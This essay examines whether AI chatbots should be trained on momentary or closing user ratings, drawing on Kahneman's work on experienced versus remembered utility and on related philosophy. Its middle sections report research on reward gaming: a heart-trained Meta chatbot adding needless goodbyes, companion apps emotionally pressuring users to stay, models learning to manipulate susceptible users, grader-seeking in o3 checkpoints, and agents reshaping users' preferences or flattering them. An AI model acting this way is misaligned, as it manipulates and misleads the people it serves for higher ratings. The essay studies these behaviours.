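Meta has tested training a public chatbot on its users' approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold any reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it to train a chatbot to get more of them.

They had good reason to choose hearts, because users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But people give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, and they often do so to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

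Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
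|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per reply, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

A 28 per cent rise took the share of replies that received a heart from about 0.1 per cent to 0.128 per cent, or one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. With a million prompts in each group, that change is far too large to be due to chance, though the evidence for the 9.7 per cent rise is weaker (p = 0.034).

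Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, and both ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. Sometimes they closed a conversation for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. Han and colleagues did not see the moderate version repeat goodbyes like this, but in one of their examples it answered a greeting in the middle of a conversation by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

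The extra goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. If each one earned hearts at twice the average rate, as goodbyes did in the training data, raising their share of replies from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would raise the overall rate by about 2 per cent, far less than the actual rise of 28 per cent. Farewells without the word "bye", such as "take care", would add to that 2 per cent. Much of the rest may come from the warmer tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionable chat.

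The experiment doesn't prove that a model learned to exploit the way people remember conversations. Users give a heart to a single message, which makes it formally a momentary rating, but they probably give some hearts for the whole conversation and attach them to the last message on the screen. If someone gets ten minutes of good help and puts a heart on the goodbye, the reward model learns that goodbyes get hearts. This is the credit assignment problem, which Han and colleagues mention as a difficulty with feedback given at the end of a long exchange.

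The model learned to bring about the moment when people give approval. It would have learned this even from a user with a perfect memory who always says thank you on leaving. To show that it also exploited distorted memory, the researchers would have needed to compare how users felt during their conversations with how they judged them afterwards, and find that training had widened the gap.

Some of the behaviour was still rating gaming. Saying goodbye to a person who has just said hello doesn't improve their experience, and they wouldn't approve of it on reflection. It resembles the tutor who stops the Spanish lesson at a high point, except that these conversations had no high point. The link between hearts and continued use was found in ordinary conversations, before any model had trained on hearts. Once a chatbot says goodbye in order to collect hearts, a heart may be a less reliable sign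 that the user will come back.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by giving hearts a low weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which would allow goodbyes where users expect them and discourage them otherwise.

### Apps that put off the goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, and most make money from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras. Their revenue depends on how much people use them, so the companies that run them have a reason to delay the end of a conversation. In 2025, researchers tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In each of 200 trials per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

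In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37 per cent) put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5 per cent and Replika at 31 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness, never pressured users, which brings the rate across all 1,200 farewells down to 31 per cent.

Most often the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss out on. In some, the chatbot's character grabbed the user by the arm.

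The same researchers then tested these replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite goodbye, they stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing it wanted to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one.

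Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral goodbye after a 15-minute chat. The reply raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but both groups expected to enjoy carrying on almost equally, at about 57. In the first experiment, the researchers examined some of the conversations that had continued, and three-quarters of the people in them had repeated that they wanted to leave.

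A closing rating might expose some of these tactics but not the most effective one. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the replies and said how they would feel about the app. Their inclination to stop using it averaged 70 out of 100 after the needy reply and 74 after the coercive one, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The average was 43 after "one more thing", the tactic that kept people longest, so it did no visible harm to their opinion of the app. However, these people were judging a scene they had read, and the neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather curt, which may have made the alternatives look better.

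The study doesn't show whether anyone designed the apps to behave this way. The researchers interpret the contrast with Flourish as a sign that a company's aims make a difference, but they leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something nobody intended. Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in ways besides its aims. On Character.ai, users create the characters themselves, so a possessive character may be following the personality a user wrote for it.

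Meta's model closed conversations early and the companion apps prolonged them, as one would expect if the model learned from approval and the apps served a business that sells attention. Prolonging a conversation would be a strange way to pursue high closing ratings, because it risks making the last moment unpleasant. If a developer switched such an app from rewarding time spent to rewarding closing ratings, the app might stop prolonging conversations and might start adding needless farewells.

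### Models that learn whom to please

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models, now several generations old, on approval from simulated users. Some of these users were open to manipulation, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

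Such a model would be hard to detect from its average behavior. If it served 98% of users well, a developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily see nothing wrong. But the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance that some of them would reward manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit this weakness, but not how many real people have it or whether it is related to how they remember a conversation.

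More recent work concerns the grader, which is whatever assigns the score during training. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often.

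At Meta, by contrast, the model didn't need any concept of a grader, because it only had to repeat a kind of message that had scored well. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could also adapt to a form of rating it had never seen in training. If it came to believe that people judge a conversation mostly by its final minutes, it could start neglecting the earlier ones before any rating had rewarded it for doing so. This remains a prediction, since Højmark and colleagues studied one run of one model and did not test ratings given at the end of a conversation.

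## The case for experience as the target

If users' momentary ratings and closing ratings disagree, a developer has to decide which to train on. The case for momentary ratings, and so for experienced utility, rests on three premises:

1. An episode is good or bad for a person through its moments.
2. Adding a painful moment to an episode can't make the episode better.
3. Adding a painful moment sometimes improves remembered utility.

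Therefore, where remembered and experienced utility differ, remembered utility is the faulty guide.

The cold-water experiment supports the third premise. But someone could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion, because a measure that fails when pain is added might work in other cases. The premises also don't establish what should replace it. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman and colleagues therefore set out conditions that any measure of an episode's total utility should meet, and determined which measure meets them.

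### From four axioms to a sum

An episode's *profile* is the curve of its instant utility over time. The profile f ⊕ g is profile f followed by profile g, 0 is a neutral stretch, and U is total utility.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a neutral stretch changes nothing | U(f ⊕ 0) = U(0 ⊕ f) = U(f) |
| 2 | Making moments better never makes the episode worse | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then U(f) ≥ U(g) |
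| 3 | Replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better | If U(f) > U(g), then U(f ⊕ h) > U(g ⊕ h) and U(h ⊕ f) > U(h ⊕ g) |
| 4 | Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time doesn't change which is better | If U(f) ≥ U(g), the same holds after adding c to a stretch of f and to an equally long stretch of g |

The peak-end rule breaks Axiom 1. An episode with pain ratings of 8, 8 and 8 has a peak-end score of 8. Adding a pain-free moment, rated 0, to the end of the episode lowers the score to 4, although the patient has suffered just as much. A plain average breaks the axiom too, because it drops from 8 to 6.

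To see how the axioms lead to a sum, cut an episode into equal pieces, each with a constant level of instant utility. Axiom 3 implies that if two episodes have a piece in common, that piece has no bearing on which episode is better. The economist W. M. Gorman had proved in 1968 that a ranking of this kind can be written as a sum with one term for each piece:

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

By Axiom 1, a piece at +5 among neutral pieces is worth the same wherever it comes, so every term must use the same function, v. By Axiom 2, v never falls as instant utility rises. Making the pieces shorter and shorter then gives

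total utility ranks episodes by ∫ v(u(t)) dt

This result needs only a ranking of moments from worse to better, a recognisable neutral point, and a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps. Axiom 4 adds that equal steps on the scale are worth the same. If the first half of an episode is at level x and the second half is neutral, raising either half by a small amount ε must be worth the same, so the step from x to x + ε counts for as much as the step from 0 to ε. Therefore v is a straight line, and total utility ranks episodes by the area under the curve of level over time, which is experienced utility.

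Under the axioms, total utility depends only on how long the person spends at each level, so a low moment counts the same at the end as at the start. Conversations of 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 are therefore equally good, but their peak-end scores are 6 and 7.

Whether Axiom 4 holds can determine which of two conversations ranks higher. If the ratings can simply be added, conversation A (7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5) beats conversation B (3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9) by 40 to 30. But if the value of a turn rated u is v(u) = u⁴, a turn rated 9 is worth about 2.7 times as much as a turn rated 7, and B wins by 13,446 to 12,630. The first three axioms allow this. A user who prefers B may be misremembering, or may have found the two excellent turns far better than their ratings show.

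### Cold water and the surgeon's choice

Nothing like that can justify choosing the longer cold-water trial. By Axiom 1, adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves it exactly as bad as before. Replacing those neutral seconds with the milder pain at the end of the long trial produces the long trial, and by Axiom 2 this can't be an improvement. The long trial therefore can't be better than the short one. The argument requires only these two axioms and the fact that the extra 30 seconds felt worse than neutral.

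The students' reports support this. None of them described the extra half-minute as pleasurable, and they felt more intense relief after the short trial. Kahneman and colleagues also mention unpublished experiments in which people compared descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side. They almost always chose the short one, although most people follow the peak-end rule when they judge such descriptions one at a time. People who see the full record therefore seem to accept the second premise, at least when they are judging descriptions.

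Kahneman and Riis go further and say that judgements from memory of this kind "violate logic". That is too strong, since a person can care about how things end without contradicting themselves. *Back to Bentham* is more careful and applies its analysis only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. The axioms show what follows from that judgement but don't supply it.

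In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) asked what this means for someone acting on another person's behalf. His example is a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure and must decide whether to stop at once or prolong the pain at a lower level so that the patient remembers the procedure as less unpleasant. Neither Kahneman nor Broome could bring himself to recommend the extra pain.

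Broome's intuition is different for pleasant episodes. Suppose a concertgoer would rather a concert end soon after the best piece than continue with pleasant but less exciting music. Broome thinks we would let her have the shorter concert. His explanation is that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes, while enjoyment matters because it is nice for the person having it, so her own valuation decides how much it counts. He sees a similar asymmetry in common views about having children. Many people think it wrong to have a child whose life would be full of pain, but see no duty to have one whose life would be full of fun.

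Broome doubts that the asymmetry can be worked out coherently, and the axioms rule it out because they imply that adding a pleasant stretch can't make an episode worse. The longer concert is therefore at least as good as the shorter one. If Broome's intuition is right, the case for experience is stronger for a user's frustration than for their enjoyment. An AI tutor could then end a Spanish lesson at its high point for a learner who really prefers short lessons, but not for the man who wanted the other half hour.

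Kahneman's reluctance can be consistent with his having helped to run the trial in which doctors prolonged colonoscopies to make the ending milder. If a milder ending brings patients back for an examination that catches a cancer early, it may spare them far more suffering than the added time causes. A sum of experienced utility over a long enough period would include that benefit.

Training an AI system to improve users' experience at the expense of their ratings can still look paternalistic. Kahneman and colleagues reject one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them, but say they don't mean to support it. They think the value of freedom and the risk of abused power are better reasons for leaving people alone. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, considered using experienced utility to judge public policy,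 partly because people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances. A developer can't avoid the problem by relying on closing ratings, since how a person judges a chat afterwards may differ from what they would choose with the whole chat in view.

### Can moments be valued separately?

Axiom 3 makes the value of one part of an episode independent of what comes before and after it, a property called *separability*. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers it perhaps the most philosophically problematic axiom. He gives an example in which the order of events changes their value. John plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays first, the game is worth 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer is worth 5, but running on a full stomach makes the game worth −3, for a total of 2.

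Kahneman and Riis answer this sort of objection by distinguishing events from the feelings they produce. Winning $1,000 and then $1,000,000 is better than winning them in the reverse order, because $1,000 hardly excites a new millionaire. Perhaps it would take $100,000 to excite the millionaire as much as an unexpected $1,000 excites someone who has won nothing. In that case, separability makes $1,000 followed by $1,000,000 as good as $1,000,000 followed by $100,000, because both sequences produce the same two amounts of joy, in a different order.

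On this reading, John's case is not a counterexample. His two afternoons contain different feelings, 6 and 7 in one and 5 and −3 in the other, while the axiom only says that 6 then 7 is as good as 7 then 6. Mitrouchev suggests limiting separability to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other. That limit would be sensible if the axiom were about rearranging events, but it is only about rearranging feelings. Moving an event can change the feeling it produces, so an AI system can't assume that an explanation rated 8 in the second turn would earn an 8 in the ninth.

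The defence works only if the rating of each moment already reflects everything relevant that came before it. Mitrouchev lists this as the axiom of *inclusiveness* in Kahneman's 2000 version of the theory. A momentary rating must include the effects of past events, such as fatigue, and of expected ones, such as fear or hope. It can therefore reflect what a person knows and remembers at that moment. If the second turn wasted a user's time and she is still annoyed in the ninth, her annoyance belongs in the rating for the ninth turn.

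This reply lets memory have some effect on a measure meant to avoid its distortions, but that measure still differs from a closing rating. Annoyance that returns for ten seconds counts for ten seconds, whereas in a closing rating it might affect how the person rates the whole conversation. A momentary rating can also reflect only what the person knows at the time. Someone who feels relieved by confident but wrong tax advice will honestly rate that moment highly.

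The sum also gives every moment the same weight, an assumption known as *time neutrality*. Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to weight times differently. A man might care more about the evening, when he plays with his cat (+7), than about getting up for work (−2). But the evening already has the higher score, so giving it extra weight risks counting the same pleasure twice.

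Mitrouchev also describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 defence of time neutrality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because "it will be on a Tuesday" is no reason to prefer more pain. He allowed that someone might have a real reason to choose the worse pain, such as becoming tougher.

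Giving extra weight to the last minute of a conversation merely because it came last seems arbitrary, like caring more about what happens on Tuesdays. The user has a reason to give it extra weight if that was when the program finally ran. But that is a reason to value the working program, which would be just as valuable if it had run in the third minute.

### What a record of moments leaves out

Even someone who accepts the axioms needs a complete record of instant utility to apply them to, and instant utility is supposed to cover everything a person feels at a given moment, whatever the cause. A slider for reporting pain may miss that a student is also frightened or curious. Someone asked how a chat is going will probably describe the chat and leave out the toothache that is making the afternoon miserable.

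It is equally hard to decide where the record should stop. Kahneman and colleagues allow an outcome to consist of several episodes, such as a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and storytelling. By the same reasoning, if a conversation about tax leads to a penalty notice months later, its outcome includes the evening the notice arrives. A longer record captures more of these effects, but it also includes more feelings with other causes, and if extended far enough it covers the person's whole life. Momentary ratings collected during a chat therefore measure only part of the experienced utility the chat produces.

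Neither problem affects the cold-water trials much. The pain probably took up most of the students' attention, and a minute of cold water has few consequences a week later. The argument for experience is strongest there and much weaker for a conversation that people have for its results.

A different worry about the first premise is that people want to understand things, finish things and do work that matters, and often accept unpleasant hours for it. Kahneman (1999) agreed in *Objective happiness* that a purely hedonic idea of instant utility would be inadequate. Kahneman and Riis later pointed out that much of what people value beyond pleasure is also felt from moment to moment, including absorption in a task, closeness to another person and a sense of purpose. Boredom and futility are felt this way too. They suggest asking people whether they are impatient for the present situation to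 end or would like it to continue, a question that applies to hard, absorbing work as well as to eating ice cream. The women who reconstructed their previous day reported at least some impatience for 55 per cent of the time.

They treat important occasions similarly. Graduating from college matters more than most mornings because a person looks forward to it for years, remembers it often and lives differently afterwards. Those earlier and later moments all enter the sum, and the moment of graduation itself gets the same weight as any other.

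This reply accounts for the sense of achievement better than for achievement itself. Suppose two students each spend 40 minutes with an AI tutor. One receives worked solutions, follows them easily and feels at a steady 7 throughout. The other struggles at 3 for half an hour, then solves the problem alone and spends the last ten minutes at 8. Their minute-by-minute totals are 280 and 170. If only the second student can solve a new problem the next day, most people would say the second had the better lesson. A longer record might reverse the totals by including the pleasure of passing an exam, but the lesson would have taught the student something even if the exam never took place.

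Kahneman and Riis support experience with a case in which the people of one country are dissatisfied with their lives but consistently cheerful, while those of another are satisfied but usually sad or angry. They expect most people to think the cheerful country is better off. But they don't make experience the only standard. They withdraw Kahneman's earlier view that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed measures of happiness, and say these evaluations matter in their own right.

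### One scale for different feelings and times

Adding up ratings requires people to use the scale in the same way throughout. Kahneman and colleagues compare feelings with temperature. If someone puts their hands in two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually have the same neutral feeling, neither hot nor cold. They argue that the point between pleasant and unpleasant can likewise anchor a scale across situations, though they concede that the scale probably changes between infancy and adulthood.

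Mitrouchev doubts that the neutral point is stable even within adult life. He describes a woman who rates tuna lower once she is rich enough to afford caviar. She may enjoy tuna less, or she may enjoy it as much as ever but demand more before she gives a high score. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman called the second possibility the "satisfaction treadmill". Users of an AI system that keeps improving could likewise give steady ratings because they feel no better than before, or because their standards have risen along with the system.

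A further difficulty is that people can have several feelings at once. To rate a moment with a single number, they might have to combine a headache, a pang of guilt, beautiful music and hope for a better future. Kahneman and Riis concede that this may be too much to ask of untrained introspection. Their main reply is that people and other animals constantly have to choose between approaching and avoiding things, so the brain must have some common currency for comparing them. They add that a question about overall happiness makes similar demands, and the same is true of a rating given at the end of an interaction.

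They think people can tell good moments from bad ones more reliably than they can say how good or bad those moments are. If only the first judgment is reliable, the argument about the longer cold-water trial still holds, because it requires only that the extra half-minute was painful. The verdict on conversations A and B would not hold, because all their turns are pleasant and the comparison depends on how much better a 9 is than a 7.

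### Making people easier to please

All these objections concern whether a sum of momentary ratings measures the right thing. Once an agent is trained to increase the sum, another problem appears, because the agent can change the person who gives the ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which a person's *cognitive state*, written θ, covers whatever affects their judgement, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ. One possible goal for the system is the *real-time reward*,

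Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action, sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows, and R_θₜ is the score given by the person as they are at that step. It is very close to a sum of momentary ratings. R measures how the person judges an action, which can differ from how they feel, but someone who has become easier to please may well score higher on both.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want this, so the first step scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later step +100. After n steps the total is

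−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

which is 0 after two steps and 800 after ten. Carroll and colleagues show that over any period longer than two steps, the system maximises real-time reward by converting Bob and keeping him converted. The original Bob would have wanted never to see such material, even if he later came to like it.

The numbers are invented, but the incentive is more general. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run than the unchanged person could, then over a long enough period the system does best by causing the change. Suppose that making a user less demanding annoys them enough to lower their ratings by 20 points in total, but afterwards raises every rating from 5 to 7. Ten further ratings make up the loss.

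Carroll and colleagues regard recommender systems trained over long periods as a real example of this objective, because these systems count each click when the user makes it. Shortening the period removes some incentives and creates others. A system that optimizes only one step ahead gains nothing from spending time converting Bob, but it gains from showing clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later.

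Having Bob rate the whole history at the end is even worse, because his earlier objection no longer counts and the agent gains by converting him even when there is only one step. Momentary ratings at least record the objection once. They also give the ending no extra weight, so the agent with 100 units of effort would again do best to spread them evenly over its ten turns. But an agent that deals with the same person for months has plenty of time to make up for one bad score.

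The change needn't be as dramatic as Bob's. Suppose a novelist uses an AI system to edit her drafts, and it praises everything. At first she rates its help at 5, because she can see the weak sentences it has missed. After some months she no longer notices weak sentences and rates the same help at 8. Every rating is honest, and she may enjoy her work more, so her experienced utility has gone up. A closing rating wouldn't reveal the problem either, because she would have changed in the same way by the time she gave it.

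Carroll and colleagues consider a safeguard that lets a system maximise real-time reward only if the person's judgements develop just as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. The rule would stop the editing system from dulling the novelist's judgement, but it would also stop the system from teaching her to spot weak sentences herself. Such teaching might lower her ratings for months and make her a better writer.

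## The case for memory as the target

Broome's surgeon could ask for the patient's consent before prolonging the pain. A philosopher's blog post, *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), notes that a patient in pain would presumably refuse. The same patient might later envy a friend who remembered an easier examination because the doctor had prolonged the pain without asking.

Both reactions are the patient's own, so respecting the patient's wishes doesn't settle what the doctor should do. The case for experience favours the refusal. Four arguments favour the later verdict: it is the person's considered judgement, it can reflect the order of events, it has effects of its own, and people plan their lives around it.

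### The person's own judgement

Psychologists who measure well-being by asking people about it often do so because they think each person is the best judge of their own life. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, starts from this premise and adds that people sometimes discover only later what an experience was worth to them. Adding up momentary ratings can't account for such discoveries, because each score stays as the person gave it and counts as much as any other. She concludes that a general measure of well-being has to allow for retrospective judgements.

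In one of Alexandrova's examples, someone is elated to hear that a rival has failed, and is later ashamed of the elation. On her view, the person now feels bad and has also decided that the earlier elation wasn't happiness. A defender of experience could account for the bad feeling, because shame is unpleasant and will lower the later ratings, but she thinks a low rating now can't capture that decision.

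Alexandrova takes another example from the philosopher Wayne Sumner. A woman lives contentedly with a partner who is using her and hides it well. When she finds out, she may decide that she was happy but not doing well, or that she was neither. Alexandrova doesn't say which answer is right, but she thinks it is for the woman to decide.

The argument supports judgments made in hindsight more clearly than ratings given at the end of a chat. Someone who feels relieved by wrong tax advice can withdraw her approval when the penalty notice arrives, but by then she has already rated the chat. Alexandrova also requires proper reflection, and a user who taps four stars while closing a window has hardly begun to reflect.

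The best reply is that momentary ratings are the person's own judgements too. Elmore (2017), in *The remembering self needs to get real about the experiencing self*, argues that the remembering self is just another experiencing self, one that is experiencing memories. It has its own temptations. For example, a person who regrets hours spent on Facebook may be enjoying the thought of being someone more serious, without having had to give up those hours. Elmore would settle such conflicts by asking which course of action brings the most happiness across all moments, including those spent looking back.

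That answer assumes the equal weighting that Alexandrova disputes. But Elmore is right that a later judgement has more authority only if it draws on something the earlier one lacked, such as more thought or new information.

Alexandrova accepts that momentary ratings are sometimes enough, as with a colonoscopy, where sparing people pain may be all that matters. But fairness may matter more than how anyone feels when judging a penal system, and dignity and autonomy count alongside feelings when deciding whether disabled people need more social workers. Choosing a measure is therefore partly a moral decision, and she thinks the person concerned should have a say in it.

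Other philosophers have defended the people who preferred the longer pain. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation that adding pain is wrong because pain is bad in itself. She offers several other interpretations of the cold-water choice, each with different values for a doctor to consider. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports her view that the preference needn't be irrational, drawing on research on pain. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

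A person could sensibly prefer an ordeal that eases off, even knowing that it contains more pain. But most of the students in the cold-water experiment seem to have been mistaken about which trial contained more pain, since they said that the longer one had caused *less* discomfort overall.

### Why the order of events might matter

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of struggle, and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and slides into disaster and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so the moments add up to the same total. Velleman expects most people to think the life that improves is better.

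One explanation is that good things count for more when they come late. The philosopher Michael Slote had suggested something like this, comparing a politician who succeeds after years out of power with one who succeeds young and then loses everything. Velleman doubts that timing is the reason. A politician who knew nothing else about his life probably wouldn't care whether he had ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties. He would care once he learned that the early success came before a collapse, or that the late success followed years of working his way up.

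On this view, the value of events depends on how they bear on one another. An election victory makes the politician's years of toil a good investment, whereas a lottery win that lets him retire makes them superfluous, even if he is just as well off from then on. Velleman says the same of misfortunes. People think it important to learn from a personal tragedy. But if only the sum counted, someone urged to do so could reply that they would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from it would make up for just as much of the loss.

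The argument for memory depends on two premises: two episodes with the same moment-by-moment ratings can differ in value because of how their events are related, and that relation often becomes clear only at the end. If both are true, a retrospective rating may be correct even when it gives the ending more weight than its share of the episode's duration.

Suppose an AI system asks a woman tedious questions for half an hour and then writes an excellent letter for her visa application. In one version, the letter is excellent because of her answers. In the other, the system ignores her answers and uses a template. She might give the same momentary ratings in both versions, but the tedium was worth enduring only in the first.

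This example doesn't support the peak-end rule. Velleman argues that no formula applied to momentary levels of well-being can give the value of a life, however it weights them by time, because it leaves out how the events relate to each other. The peak-end rule is such a formula, and it gives both versions of the visa conversation the same score. An ending deserves extra weight only when it changes what the earlier events amounted to.

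In Velleman's account, a person has two sets of interests, one in being well off at particular moments and the other in having a good life. Neither is just a rough estimate of the other, and the second does not overrule the first. For example, a misfortune that someone learns from was as bad at the time as one they learned nothing from.

According to Dorsey (2015), the idea that a life is better when it improves over time is so plausible that many people have taken it as decisive evidence against valuing a life by adding up its moments. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) raises doubts about this view by separating the claim that a life's value depends on relations among its parts from the claim that these relations are narrative ones. Someone could accept the visa example because the questions caused the good letter, without thinking it matters whether the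 half hour made a good story.

Those who judge a life by its moments have replied in two ways. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that narrative matters only when it affects what people experience, and that no period of life counts for less than another. *A new well-being atomism* keeps the principle that a life's value depends solely on the value of its moments, but its account of momentary value is meant to include what matters on the narrative view. If this account succeeds, the woman's tedious half hour was better for her if her answers were useful, even though it felt the same. A developer could not learn this from her momentary ratings alone.

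Whichever side is right, the argument does little to justify the choice of the students who preferred the longer cold-water trial. Velleman accepts that a life with almost no narrative structure, such as one spent semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, would be worth only the sum of its moments. A minute with one hand in cold water is much closer to that than to a political career, since the last 30 seconds of the longer trial didn't give the first 60 a purpose.

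### What a memory does afterwards

*Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) separates two roles of memory. People use memory to judge a past episode, and that judgement is its remembered utility. Remembering can also bring new pleasure or pain. The man whose symphony ended with a screech may relive the disappointment for years and flinch whenever he hears the piece again.

Improving the memory of an episode may do more good than improving the episode itself, because an episode lasts for minutes or days, while its memory can last for decades and affect what the person does next. Economists who study "memorable goods", such as honeymoons, similarly count the pleasure of remembering them as part of what the buyer gets.

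Remembering an experience may add little to the pleasure of having it. Kahneman estimated that in four years he had spent about 25 minutes recalling a three-week trip to Antarctica, the best holiday he had ever had. Looking through the 600 photographs would have taken another hour. At 16 waking hours a day, the trip gave him 336 hours of experience, so an hour and a half of equally pleasant memories would add less than half a per cent. Kahneman admitted that he might be unusually uninterested in his memories, but even someone who spent ten times as long remembering would add less than 5 per cent.

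Memories probably matter more through the choices they lead to. In the spring-break study, only the students' memories directly predicted whether they wanted to go again. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people can learn from past pleasure and pain only as they remember them. The same seems to hold for other animals. In a 1954 experiment they cite, the fear rats showed after repeated electric shocks depended on the strength of the shocks but not on their duration.

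If the memory is distorted, though, people will learn the wrong lesson from it. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. When asked which they wanted to hear again, they tended to choose the longer version. Each person made ten choices, five of them between a long and a short sound, and the pattern didn't change over the course of the ten.

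The same distortion can make a bad habit look attractive. Suppose ten minutes of pleasure at +8 always leads to 90 minutes of mild misery at −1. Multiplying each rating by its duration in minutes gives a total of 80 − 90 = −10, so the person would be better off without the whole episode. But the peak-end score is (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5, so someone who follows the peak-end rule will remember the episode as good and repeat it. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

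The argument from consequences shows that memories matter, but not that they are accurate. A longer record of experience would include the later effects of those memories, so the argument is an objection to stopping the record when the episode ends.

### What people plan for

For many years Kahneman treated experience as the reality and judgements about it as biased reports. He later concluded that people don't organise their lives around experience. *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* (Quartz, 2018) quotes him as saying they want "to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives". His research had found that time with friends makes people happy, but people with long-term goals often don't give it priority.

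Unemployment shows how much momentary feeling and life satisfaction can differ. Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that the days of unemployed people felt about as good overall as those of people with jobs. The unemployed enjoyed comparable activities less, but they spent less time working, which people tend not to enjoy. Yet unemployment greatly lowers life satisfaction, and the unemployed often search desperately for jobs. A policymaker who considered only momentary feeling would see little wrong with their situation.

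The argument from planning is that people making long-term decisions aim at a life they can look back on with satisfaction, and a standard for how well they are doing should match what they want for themselves. Kahneman found this hard to answer. In a conversation at Oxford in 2022, he said that people want a good story for their life, and that he had been left with a theory of well-being that didn't fit what they wanted. But he denied having adopted life satisfaction as the right measure instead. He said he was baffled, didn't know how to solve the problem and had moved on to other things.

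The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan questioned both premises from the audience. Only 60 per cent of a few hundred students at the London School of Economics had said they would choose life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness, so the preference isn't universal, though Dolan acknowledged that the students don't represent people in general. He added that people often misjudge what will make them happy, so their goals may be a poor guide to what is good for them. Kahneman replied that he had been talking about long-term decisions, and that in the short term he preferred good experiences himself.

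Kahneman's change of mind gives only limited support to ratings given at the end of a chat. He changed his mind about what people want from their lives, and satisfaction with a life depends largely on conventional success. A rating of a 20-minute chat covers much less, and few people plan a chat so that they can look back on it years later.

### A forgotten holiday and a forgotten operation

In his 2010 talk, Kahneman asked his audience whether they would still choose the same next holiday if they knew that afterwards all their photographs would be destroyed and a drug would erase their memory of it. If not, he said, their two selves are in conflict.

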